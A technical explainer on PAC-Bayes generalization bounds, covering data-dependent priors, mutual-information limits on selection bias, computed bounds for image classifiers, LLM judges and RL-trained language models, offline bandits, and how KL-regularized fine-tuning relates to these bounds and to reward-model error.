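A designer who chooses the prior to favour a winner they have already found can make the KL divergence as small as they like, but the theorem no longer applies. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) proves an inequality that holds even when the prior depends on the data. In the version that leads to the bound without λ, the ln(2√n/δ) added to KL(Q‖P) becomes ln(ξ/δ). The charge missing from the KL divergence moves into ξ, the average of exp(n·kl(score, value)) over samples and over candidates drawn from the prior.

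If the designer fixes the prior in advance, Maurer's result limits ξ to 2√n, so ln ξ adds at most 4.1 nats. If the prior puts all its probability on whichever policy won, ξ is the average of the winner's exponential, which is much larger. In the example with a million equally good policies, Pinsker's inequality and the average bias of 0.077 show that ln ξ is at least about 12 nats. It is at most 18, because the winner's exponential cannot exceed the sum of all million. The bound with a prior fixed in advance charges 13.8 + 4.1, which is also about 18. Choosing the prior afterwards sets the KL divergence to zero, but the larger ξ restores most or all of the charge.

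A less blatant version is to try several priors and report the best result. This is legitimate if the designer lists the priors before seeing the scores and splits δ among them. An even split among twenty priors raises the bound as much as an extra ln 20, or about 3 nats, of KL divergence. If the designer instead keeps inventing priors until one works, there is no fixed list to split δ among. A reader can't tell from the final number which of these happened, so they need a reliable record of when the designer fixed the prior before they can trust a small KL divergence.

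### Priors that learn from data

The simplest way for the designer to use data in the prior is to form it from the first m trials and compute the bound on the other n − m. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) states the resulting theorem for policies and traces the technique to Matthias Seeger. Only the score in the bound has to leave out the first m trials. The selector can still use all n to choose Q, as *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) points out.

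Suppose the designer uses the first 200 trials to narrow the million policies to the 1,000 most promising, and the prior is uniform over those. The KL divergence for selecting one of them is 6.9 nats, and with 800 trials left for scoring, the margin is 0.093, compared with 0.102 for the winner without a split. If the same narrowing takes 500 trials, the margin rises to 0.117. With only 500 trials left for scoring, the designer would have to narrow the million to about 39 policies to improve on 0.102. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) reports the same trade-off in practice: splitting strengthened the bounds on some data sets and weakened them on others.

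Ordinary testing on fresh data is the extreme case. The designer uses the first part of the data to pick one policy and chooses a prior that puts all its probability on that policy, so the KL divergence is zero. With 500 test trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.055. But the designer can't use those 500 trials to pick the policy.

A second approach keeps all the trials for scoring but limits how much the prior can learn from any one of them. Alquier describes a theorem by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy for priors that come from a *differentially private* procedure. This is a randomized procedure in which replacing one trial multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η. The theorem adds

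ln 2 + nη²/2 + η√(n·ln(4/δ)/2)

to the charge. In the running example this comes to 4.3 nats for η = 0.05 and 10.4 nats for η = 0.1. So unless the prior depends very weakly on each trial, the extra charge uses up most of what a better prior could save.

Rivasplata and colleagues also allow the prior to be a Gibbs distribution built from the scores. Their bound then adds a term that grows with how strongly the prior responds to the scores. At n = 1,000 the bound's margin is at least 0.189 even when Q equals this prior, so it would not help here. The bound has no ln n term, but this is an advantage only for much larger samples.

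Catoni's localized priors reweight candidates by their unknown true values, and a formula in Alquier's tutorial shows how much this can reduce the KL charge. If the reweighting factor is exp(β × value), the charge for selecting the best candidate is the logarithm of a sum over all candidates, in which each one contributes exp(−β × its shortfall from the best). Suppose 1,000 of the million policies are tied for best and the other 999,000 are worse by 0.1. With β = 100, the worse policies together add only about 45 to the sum, so the charge is ln 1,045, or about 7 nats instead of 13.8. Catoni's computable bound adds further terms, and its user has to set both β and λ.

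### The cheapest prior

For a given selection rule, one prior minimizes the average KL divergence. Imagine drawing many samples, running the rule on each, and averaging the resulting posteriors. Call the average Q̄. The log density ratio splits as ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P), and averaging over candidates and samples gives

average KL(Q‖P) = average KL(Q‖Q̄) + KL(Q̄‖P).

The prior affects only the last term, which is zero when P = Q̄, so the average posterior is the prior that minimizes the expected KL divergence. Dziugaite and colleagues credit the idea to John Langford and Avrim Blum in 2003, and van Erven recalls McAllester calling it "Langford's prior" at a workshop.

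The remaining term, the average KL(Q‖Q̄), is the mutual information between the sample and the selected candidate. If all million policies are equally good, each wins equally often, so the uniform prior already gives the smallest average KL divergence, and the mutual information is 13.8 nats. If one policy is so good that it wins in 99% of samples, and the others split the remaining 1% equally, the mutual information falls to 0.19 nats. With the prior that minimises the average, the KL divergence is then almost zero when that policy wins and 18.4 nats when any other does.

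Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn mutual information into a direct limit on selection bias:

average of (score − value) for the selected candidate ≤ σ√(2I).

Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. The errors must be at least as light-tailed as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, meaning that the average of exp(t × error) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. For an average of n rewards between 0 and 1, the limit becomes √(I/(2n)), the same as the averaged PAC-Bayes bound with prior Q̄. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) also minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound over the prior to study how quickly estimators converge.

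For a uniform draw from the best m₀ of m equally good candidates, the limit on the bias is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)). In the running example, the limit is 0.083 for the winner, whose actual bias is 0.077, and 0.059 for a draw from the best 1,000, where the actual bias is 0.053. If one policy wins 99% of the time, the limit drops to 0.010, which is consistent with Smith and Winkler's finding that the bias is smaller when there is a strong favourite.

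Only the information that a choice carries about the scores counts toward selection bias. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who measures many biological markers, selects the one with the highest variance, and reports its mean. With Gaussian data, the sample mean and sample variance are independent, so the reported mean has no selection bias even though the choice depended heavily on the data.

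They also tested whether randomizing the choice helps. In a simulation with 1,000 real effects among 100,000 null ones, they selected 100 either by taking the highest scores or by sampling from a Gibbs distribution. When the effects were strong, both methods almost always picked real ones, and sampling had much less bias. With effects of intermediate strength, sampling still had less bias but picked more null effects, which can outweigh the benefit of a less biased score.

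*Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) argues that mutual information is not fundamental to these limits, and that errors with heavier tails call for other measures of dependence. Mutual information also depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so a designer usually can't compute it, whereas the KL divergence from a chosen prior is known.

Among priors that ignore the sample, the average posterior Q̄ gives the smallest expected KL divergence, but a prior that depends on some of the data can give a tighter bound. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a classification problem with 100 training examples, in which most of the input is noise. The algorithm goes through the examples once and takes smaller and smaller steps, so the noise in the first few examples has the largest effect on the final weights. Q̄ doesn't depend on the noise in the particular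 sample, and the bound it gives on the error rate is above 100%. When the prior can depend on the first 24 examples and the bound is computed on only the other 76, it falls to about 15%. Computing either prior exactly requires the true distribution of the data, so in practice a designer has to approximate the prior.

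## How tight are these bounds for real networks and policies?

A PAC-Bayes margin depends on the KL divergence divided by the number of trials, so a network trained on tens of thousands of examples can diverge from its prior by thousands of nats and still have a non-vacuous guarantee. Most computed bounds are for classifiers and put an upper limit on the error rate, which is equivalent to a lower limit on accuracy.

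### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks learned to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. Dziugaite and Roy first trained each network normally. Then they replaced every weight with a Gaussian distribution around its trained value, and adjusted the centres and widths to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. A weight that hardly affects the errors can have a wide distribution, which lowers the KL divergence.

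Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. These weights don't depend on the data, and training usually ends closer to them than to zero, so the distance term in the KL divergence is smaller. They picked the prior's width from a list and divided the failure probability among the list's entries.

One of the networks had 471,000 weights. A union bound over 8-bit settings of those weights would have a complexity term of 2.6 million nats, but the KL divergence was only 5,144 nats. Using the kl(score, value) version, the resulting bound on the error rate was 16.1%, and the randomized network's test error was about 3.4%. The square-root version would have given a bound of roughly 25%. Across six architectures, the kl(score, value) bounds ranged from 16% to 22%.

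Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of the same design on random labels. It memorized almost all of them and did no better than chance on new images. Its KL divergence was 201,131 nats, and its bound was vacuous, as it had to be. A bound based on the number of weights would have given both networks the same penalty.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, got bounds much closer to the measured error. For a convolutional network trained to recognize all ten digits, the best bound with a prior centred on random weights was 21.7%, against a test error of 5.1%. When they trained the centre of the prior on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, the bound fell to 1.55% and the test error to 1.04%. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using 70% of the data for the prior gave a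 bound of 16.7%, against a test error of 14.8%.

In these tightest results, nearly all the learning happened while training the prior. The CIFAR-10 network at the prior's centre already had a test error of 14.9%, and the KL divergence was only about 5 nats, for a bound computed on the remaining 15,000 images. If that network had been tested directly on those images and had the same error rate, Hoeffding's inequality would have given an upper bound of about 15.9% with 95% confidence. The bounds with random starting weights better test how well the KL divergence accounts for learning, and they exceed the measured error by at least 12 percentage points.

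### Bounds from compressed networks

Compressing a trained network also gives a bound, with the length of the compressed file as the complexity term. This is the Occam bound again, and its guarantee applies to the single set of weights that is deployed.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this method on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and called its own bounds "far from tight". The paper considers a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, and estimates that compressing it to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size the paper had achieved, would give a sharp bound. A 30 KiB file is about 170,000 nats, so with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the kl version of the bound would limit the network's error to about 32%, close to its 30% test error. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) found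 that networks trained on structured data are much more compressible than researchers had known, and obtained tighter bounds as a result.

The same approach works for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They bounded the loss in predicting text and counted each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, 2024) point out that this method compressed models so severely that they wrote poor text. Their own method counts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses martingales, which are sequences whose next step averages zero given everything before it. Counting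 tokens gives many more examples, so the models need less compression, and the bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

Larger models need not have worse bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studied models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The bound depends on the number of parameters per token, which stays roughly constant as these models grow, and on two quantities that shrink: how much the loss varies between tokens and how much performance is lost by rounding the weights.

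By November 2026, some fine-tuned models had bounds within a few points of their measured error. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied five language models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. Because the original model is fixed before the data come in, only the fine-tuning adds to the KL term. Standard LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the model's frozen weights, gave vacuous bounds in every case, and its updates took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest data set.

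The LoRA-GT variant gave the tightest bounds. It trains between one and four numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits each, and stores one scale for the whole model. For a judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the smallest such update takes 80 bits. Without the shared scale, it would take 576 bits. The 80 bits and the code that marks where the description ends together add at most 63 nats to the KL term.

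| Source | Model and data | Prior | Charge per example (nats) | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 471,000 weights, two-class MNIST | Gaussian at random starting weights | 0.09 (KL) | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | Gaussian at random starting weights | 0.10 (KL) | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | Trained on part of the data | 0.0001 (KL) | 1.55% | 1.04% |
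| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 70% of the data | 0.0003 (KL) | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Lamb and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter judge, 792 examples | Favours short descriptions | about 0.1 (length) | 38.2% | 14.3% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Same judge, 300,567 examples | Favours short descriptions | about 0.001 (length) | 20.0% | 18.2% |

When the charge is about 0.1 nats per example, the bound is 12 to 24 percentage points above the measured error, whether the charge comes from a KL divergence between Gaussians or from a file length. When the charge is about 0.001 nats per example or less, the gap is at most 2 points.

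*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile such measures are, questions whether tight compression bounds explain why networks generalize. A heavily compressed network makes more training errors, so its bound may mostly measure the quality of the compression. The compressed LoRA-GT judges lost accuracy in this way, with error rates on the largest data set 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than those of the ordinary LoRA judges. Their bounds don't explain why the more accurate judges work. *Position* also found that the KL term in one compression bound barely changed with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how much data the learner had.

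### Improving a policy from its own logs

A recommender system records which item it showed each user and whether the user clicked, but not what would have happened with another item. Finding a better policy from such records is an *offline contextual bandit* problem. The policy that produced the records is the *logging policy*. Importance weighting estimates how a new policy would have done by multiplying each logged reward by the ratio of the logged action's density under the new policy to its density under the logging policy.

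The logging policy is a natural prior. In *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) treat a policy as a probability distribution over decision rules, each of which picks one action in every context. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution is from the logging policy's. Their procedure finds the policy with the best guaranteed reward and deploys it only if that guarantee exceeds the logging policy's reward, which can be estimated from the logs with little error. Otherwise the operator keeps the logging policy and collects more data.

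Whether a guarantee clears that bar depends heavily on the importance weights. If the logging policy rarely chose some action, a single reward for it can count hundreds of times. A common remedy is to treat every logging probability below a threshold τ as if it were τ, which keeps the weights below 1/τ and makes the estimate cautious on average. One of the bounds that Sakhi and colleagues start from then says, for rewards between 0 and 1,

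value(Q) ≥ estimate(Q) − 2B/(τn) − √(2B(1/τ − estimate(Q))/(τn)),

where B = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) and n is the number of logged interactions.

Suppose there are a million interactions, τ is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the logging policy earns 0.40 on average. A new policy has an estimated reward of 0.60 and a KL divergence of 100 nats. The margin is 0.146, so the new policy earns at least 0.454 and the operator can deploy it. If its estimated reward were 0.50, the guaranteed reward would be only 0.353, and the operator would keep the logging policy. With τ = 0.01, which a system with many possible actions might need, the margin grows to about 1.5 and the bound is vacuous.

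Sakhi and colleagues consider this bound far from optimal for bandits and derive tighter ones. In their experiments, the new bounds could guarantee an improvement over the logging policy in practical settings, without held-out data.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) computes bounds for a language model with 4 billion parameters. The policy is the language model, and each trial is a problem it tries to solve. A program checks each answer and gives a reward, for example by running unit tests on code.

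Language models sample their words at random, so the same policy can succeed or fail on the same problem. To apply the theory, the paper writes each response as a fixed function of the problem, the policy and random noise. The noise has the same distribution for every policy, so the paper can treat it as part of the random trial. With 64 responses per problem, this extra randomness increases the main part of the margin by only an eighth.

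The procedure first trains a large LoRA update by reinforcement learning. It then trains a much smaller student update, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the large one, and rounds each number to one of five values. Only the student's final description counts toward the bound's penalty for selection, so the procedure can search in any way. Training the student directly by reinforcement learning, without the large update, lowered the bound by 15% on average.

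The student descriptions took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy shrinks with more training data. It is about 11 points for the mathematics student, which has a description of 7,726 bits and 456,285 training problems. The student that writes database queries has a slightly longer description, but it has 2.5 million training problems and a gap of about 6 points.

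Compression reduced performance here too, with the students keeping 84–97% of the larger models' performance. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown the largest deployed models can be compressed this far without losing reward.

### Robots, long tasks and dependent data

Anirudh Majumdar and colleagues used PAC-Bayes bounds to train robot controllers, a method they call PAC-Bayes control. Each trial is a whole run in one environment, such as a room with obstacles in random positions. The bound limits a controller's average loss in new environments drawn from the same distribution. They applied the method to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and to a small drone flying among real obstacles.

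Treating a whole run as one trial is also the simplest way to handle long tasks. The steps within a run depend on one another, but the theorem only requires the runs to be independent. In the database task from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each trial includes up to five exchanges between the model and the database. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the length of the task doesn't appear in the bound.

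When rewards add up over a run, the margin on the total grows with the run's length. If each of 100 steps can earn between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 on the average reward is 5 points on the total, which is too wide to distinguish two policies whose totals differ by one point. The problem is worse with data logged from another policy, because a run's importance weight is the product of the weights for its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 logged actions, the run has a weight of about a million. Running the new policy to collect data avoids these weights, but it has to be run before there is a guarantee.

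Only independent trials count toward the number of trials in the bound. Ten responses to the same question tell us less about new questions than one response to each of ten questions. Future cases must also come from the same distribution as the trials. Lamb and colleagues say that a judge's certificate no longer holds if the operator changes the model being judged, its system prompt or the kind of requests it receives. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their students on the other three subjects using new labelled problems. Nine of the twelve combinations of student and subject had a guaranteed accuracy above the original model's, but the database student's guarantee for mathematics was 4 points below it. Those guarantees came from the new problems alone, because the original bound doesn't carry over to another subject.

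### An easy task with no useful bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can be useless even when a task is easy to learn and the data are independent. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Roi Livni and Shay Moran study the task of learning a threshold, where numbers above the threshold are labelled 1 and all others 0. A learner can do this from a modest number of examples by placing the threshold anywhere between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. They proved that for any algorithm that learns this task, the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large for some distribution of data.

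A simple case shows how this can happen with a prior fixed in advance. If there are N possible thresholds, at least one has a prior probability of 1/N or less. Suppose half the data lie just below that threshold and half just above it, with no other threshold in between. Every other threshold is wrong half the time, so an accurate posterior must put nearly all its probability on the right one, which makes its KL divergence from the prior about ln N or more. This grows without limit as N increases, even though the learner needs only one example from each side to identify the threshold.

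One way around this limitation is to let the prior depend on the data. In this case a few examples are enough to locate the threshold, and a prior concentrated there reduces the divergence on the remaining examples to zero. Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a more general solution in 2021. Their prior may depend on a pool that mixes the training examples with a second sample of the same size, but not on which examples came from which sample. This gives useful bounds for thresholds and for the other classes that are learnable in classical theory. The limitation therefore applies to priors chosen without the sample, and a large KL divergence from such a prior doesn't prove that a policy has overfitted.

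### Certificate, ranking or objective?

A bound certifies a policy when its assumptions hold and the guaranteed value beats the alternative, such as the logging policy or the original model. The database and mathematics students meet both conditions. However, a fresh test set often gives a better guarantee. With 4,096 new mathematics problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2 points instead of 11, and it applies equally well to the larger model that had to be compressed.

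PAC-Bayes certificates are most useful when labelled data are scarce. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with ordinary tests that hold out part of the training data. On the two smallest data sets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter until about 10% of the data was held out. On a data set of 28,984 examples, the ordinary test was better with only about 1% held out.

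Using bounds to rank policies is riskier, because a tighter bound doesn't imply a better policy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with four different objectives and a prior centred on random weights. The network with the loosest bound, 36.5%, had the lowest test error, 1.5%. Its objective gave less weight to the KL term, so training moved the network further from the prior. The network with the tightest bound had a test error of 5.1%. The ranking can still be reasonable among similar candidates. When Lamb and colleagues used the bound to choose between versions of one judge, the average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they used held-out data.

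A bound can also suggest a training objective, such as the score minus a penalty for KL divergence. If the designer weakens the penalty to get better results, maximizing the objective no longer maximizes the guarantee. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this with their best objective for the digit network, test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the error bound rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. They could still compute a valid bound after training by using the full penalty.

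Sakhi and colleagues criticize earlier bandit methods that replaced parts of a bound with an adjustable constant and never restored them. Designers chose the constant using the same unreliable importance-weighted estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against, and in some experiments the policies failed to improve on the logging policy. A policy trained this way may be excellent, but certifying it requires a separate test or a properly computed bound.

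## Is KL-regularized fine-tuning what a PAC-Bayes bound recommends?

A PAC-Bayes bound only partly supports KL-regularized fine-tuning. The distribution that maximizes a PAC-Bayes guarantee has the same formula as the best policy under KL-regularized fine-tuning. But when the error comes from a finite sample of prompts, the guarantee uses the KL divergence between distributions over a model's weights, while fine-tuning penalizes the divergence between distributions over its responses. When the reward model itself is wrong, a different inequality, which doesn't involve sampling, justifies fine-tuning's penalty.

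### The distribution with the best guarantee

For a fixed λ, the theorem guarantees that value(Q) is at least score(Q) − KL(Q‖P)/λ, minus terms that don't depend on Q. A selector who wants the best guarantee should therefore maximize

score(Q) − KL(Q‖P)/λ.

The solution is the *Gibbs distribution*, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the exponential of λ times its score:

G(h) = P(h) · exp(λ·score(h)) / Z.

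Z is the average of exp(λ·score) under the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that G is the solution, write ln(Q/G) as ln(Q/P) − λ·score + ln Z, average under Q and rearrange:

score(Q) − KL(Q‖P)/λ = (ln Z)/λ − KL(Q‖G)/λ.

The term (ln Z)/λ is the same for every Q, and KL(Q‖G) is zero only when Q = G, so G gives the best guarantee. Any other Q weakens the guarantee by exactly KL(Q‖G)/λ. Alquier gets the same optimum from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the identity for policies.

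In the earlier example, a million policies each have a true value of 0.5 and a score from 1,000 trials. With λ = 200, a policy that scores 0.55 is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely under G as one that scores 0.50. The average score under G is about 0.55, and the KL divergence is about 5 nats. Subtracting the margin of 0.065 from the average score gives a guaranteed value of 0.485.

No distribution within 5 nats of the prior has a higher average score than G. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the corresponding result for policies: if the designer limits the divergence instead of penalizing it, the optimum is still a Gibbs distribution, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

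Alquier warns that a badly chosen λ does more harm to a selector who draws from the Gibbs distribution than to one who takes the top scorer. The top scorer is the same whatever λ is, so a bad λ only weakens its guarantee. With the Gibbs distribution, λ also affects which candidates the selector is likely to draw.

### The same formula in fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a base policy, usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. The model writes responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions maximize

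average reward − β·KL(π‖base),

where π is the policy in training and the divergence is between the two policies' distributions over responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. In practice, the trainer subtracts β·ln(π(y)/base(y)) from the reward of each sampled response y. Averaged over responses from π, this deduction is the KL penalty.

The penalty did not come from PAC-Bayes theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019. Todorov's optimal controllers already had the exponential form, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. For a given prompt, the best policy is

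π*(y) = base(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / Z.

This is the Gibbs distribution with responses as candidates, the base policy as the prior, the reward as the score and β = 1/λ. (Some papers, including Mroueh's, write β for the inverse.) The penalty strength β is the increase in expected reward needed to justify one more nat of divergence. It also sets the scale on which reward differences matter. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e times what it was under the base policy.

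Suppose the base policy has three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 43%, 31% and 26%. The average reward rises from 0.11 to 0.83, and the KL divergence is 0.92 nats. With β = 0.1, the third response gets more than 99.9% of the probability, and the divergence is close to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A response that the base policy never produces keeps zero probability for any positive β.

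### What does the Bayesian reading add?

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. For example, let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and let β = 1. Then π* is the base policy's distribution over responses, conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Suppose the base policy writes a joke 90% of the time and a response that is certain to be inoffensive the other 10%. If the joke has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, π* writes it about 82% of the time.

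By the identity above, maximizing the KL-regularized objective is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call this *variational inference*, which means approximating a posterior by the closest distribution in a family they can work with. Here, the family is the set of policies the network can represent.

On this reading, the penalty has a purpose even when the reward is perfect. With β = 0, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, and if there is only one, the model always writes it. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and cite studies of translation, summarization and code generation in which maximizing reward made the text less fluent and less varied. A PAC-Bayes bound gives no reason to avoid collapse if every score equals the true value, because there is then no selection bias to correct and the best penalty is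 zero.

The disagreement is about whether the designer wants variety for its own sake. If someone wants a chatbot to write many different poems, a reward for single poems can't express that preference. In translation, though, only the best output may matter. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a full distribution is still useful, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor.

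The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A designer who wants a chatbot never to swear can make the target the base policy with all swearing removed and the other responses in their original proportions. The designer can then train a network to approximate that target or draw samples from it directly. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, used sampling with models whose weights they couldn't change. They ran several copies of an agent in parallel and, at certain steps, used a small network trained to predict future reward to choose which runs to drop and which to duplicate. In simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this worked better than prompting alone. With enough computation, it also outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method that trains the weights.

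Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. The natural value of β is 1 if the reward is a log-likelihood, but a reward model's output usually isn't one. They also could not explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training, a pattern Anthropic researchers had reported. We can partly fill both gaps by looking at the size of the errors and rewards instead of treating the reward as evidence.

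### Weights and responses

Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to a finite set of prompts means treating each set of network weights as a candidate and each randomly drawn prompt as a trial. KL(Q‖P) then compares distributions over weights, and it accounts for the possibility that the chosen weights happen to suit those particular prompts. The KL penalty in fine-tuning instead measures how much the distribution of responses to a given prompt has changed.

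The two divergences are related. Suppose we draw weights from P, give the network a prompt and sample a response, then do the same with weights from Q. For every prompt,

KL(responses under Q ‖ responses under P) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which states that putting two distributions through the same random procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here, the procedure is running the network with the given weights.

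The proof compares the joint distribution of weights and response when the weights are drawn from Q with the one when they are drawn from P. Given the weights, the response has the same probability in both cases, so that probability cancels in the density ratio, and the divergence between the joint distributions is KL(Q‖P). This also equals the divergence between the two response distributions plus the average divergence between the weight distributions given the response. The second term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

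Keeping the weights close to the prior therefore keeps the responses close too, but a small change in the responses does not guarantee that the policy generalizes. For example, a base policy might answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each candidate is a table with a fixed answer to every possible question, and the prior is uniform over the tables. Training fills in the right answers to 1,000 questions and leaves the rest of the table random. The trained policy scores 1.0 on the training questions and 0.5 on new ones.

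The response divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each training question and zero on all others. The divergence over tables is 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats. In the bound without λ (with δ = 0.05), 693 nats give a margin of 0.59 and a correct guarantee of 0.41. Using 0.69 nats in the same formula would give a margin of 0.06 and a false guarantee of 0.94 for a policy that is right half the time.

The sampling theorem does apply to responses when the responses are the candidates. If a designer has one prompt and scores each possible response by the average of n independent ratings, the base policy is a valid prior, and the KL penalty on responses is the PAC-Bayes penalty for selection. A reward model is different because using more prompts doesn't change its error on a given response.

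### A reward model with fixed errors

Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response y, that is, the learned reward minus the true reward. Suppose the reward model is fixed before fine-tuning begins. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with the base policy as the prior and λe as the function f, gives for every policy π and every λ > 0

average error under π ≤ (KL(π‖base) + ln(average of exp(λe) under base)) / λ.

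The inequality involves no sample of prompts and no failure probability, and it holds for all values of λ at once.

To get a number from it, we need to know how common large errors are. Suppose the errors average zero under the base policy and are *sub-Gaussian* with standard deviation σ, which is the light-tail condition in Russo and Zou's limit on selection bias. The average of exp(λe) is then at most exp(λ²σ²/2), so the right side is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

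average error under π ≤ σ√(2KL(π‖base)).

Assuming that the reward model's errors average to zero loses little, because a model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

The true reward is the learned reward minus the error, so

true reward of π ≥ learned reward of π − KL(π‖base)/λ − λσ²/2.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the learned reward minus KL/λ maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. This is the objective of KL-regularized fine-tuning with β = 1/λ. In this case, the penalty that practitioners use follows from the theory, and it applies to the same divergence they measure.

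The learned reward has the same kind of limit as the error. Mroueh proves that if the learned reward is sub-Gaussian under the base policy with standard deviation s, no policy can raise its average by more than s√(2KL). For a given KL, the limit depends only on the base policy and the reward, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. When the learned reward is Gaussian, the Gibbs distribution reaches the limit, which fits the √KL pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained.

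Let s = 1 and σ = 0.5, and suppose fine-tuning uses 5 nats of KL divergence. The learned reward rises by 3.16. At most 1.58 of that can be error, so the true reward rises by at least 1.58. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of the true reward, the true reward rises by 2.37 and the other 0.79 is error. In the worst case, all responses have the same true reward, like Smith and Winkler's equally good candidates. Then σ equals s, and the whole gain of 3.16 is error.

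### How strong should the penalty be?

The best λ in the PAC-Bayes bound for sampling error is √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))). With n = 1,000, KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, λ is 253, so β is about 0.004. The best β for a fixed reward error is σ/√(2KL). The table uses KL = 5 throughout and σ = 0.1 for the reward error.

| Prompts | β for sampling error | β for fixed reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.032 |
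| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.032 |

Both columns come from the same formula. The version for sampling error replaces σ with the sampling noise, which is at most 1/(2√n), and adds ln(1/δ) to the KL divergence. Sampling noise averages out over more prompts, so the penalty against it can shrink, but more prompts don't correct a reward model's mistakes. If a team collects 100 times as many prompts and cuts β tenfold, it has adjusted for sampling error but weakened its protection against reward error. Better preference data can help by reducing σ.

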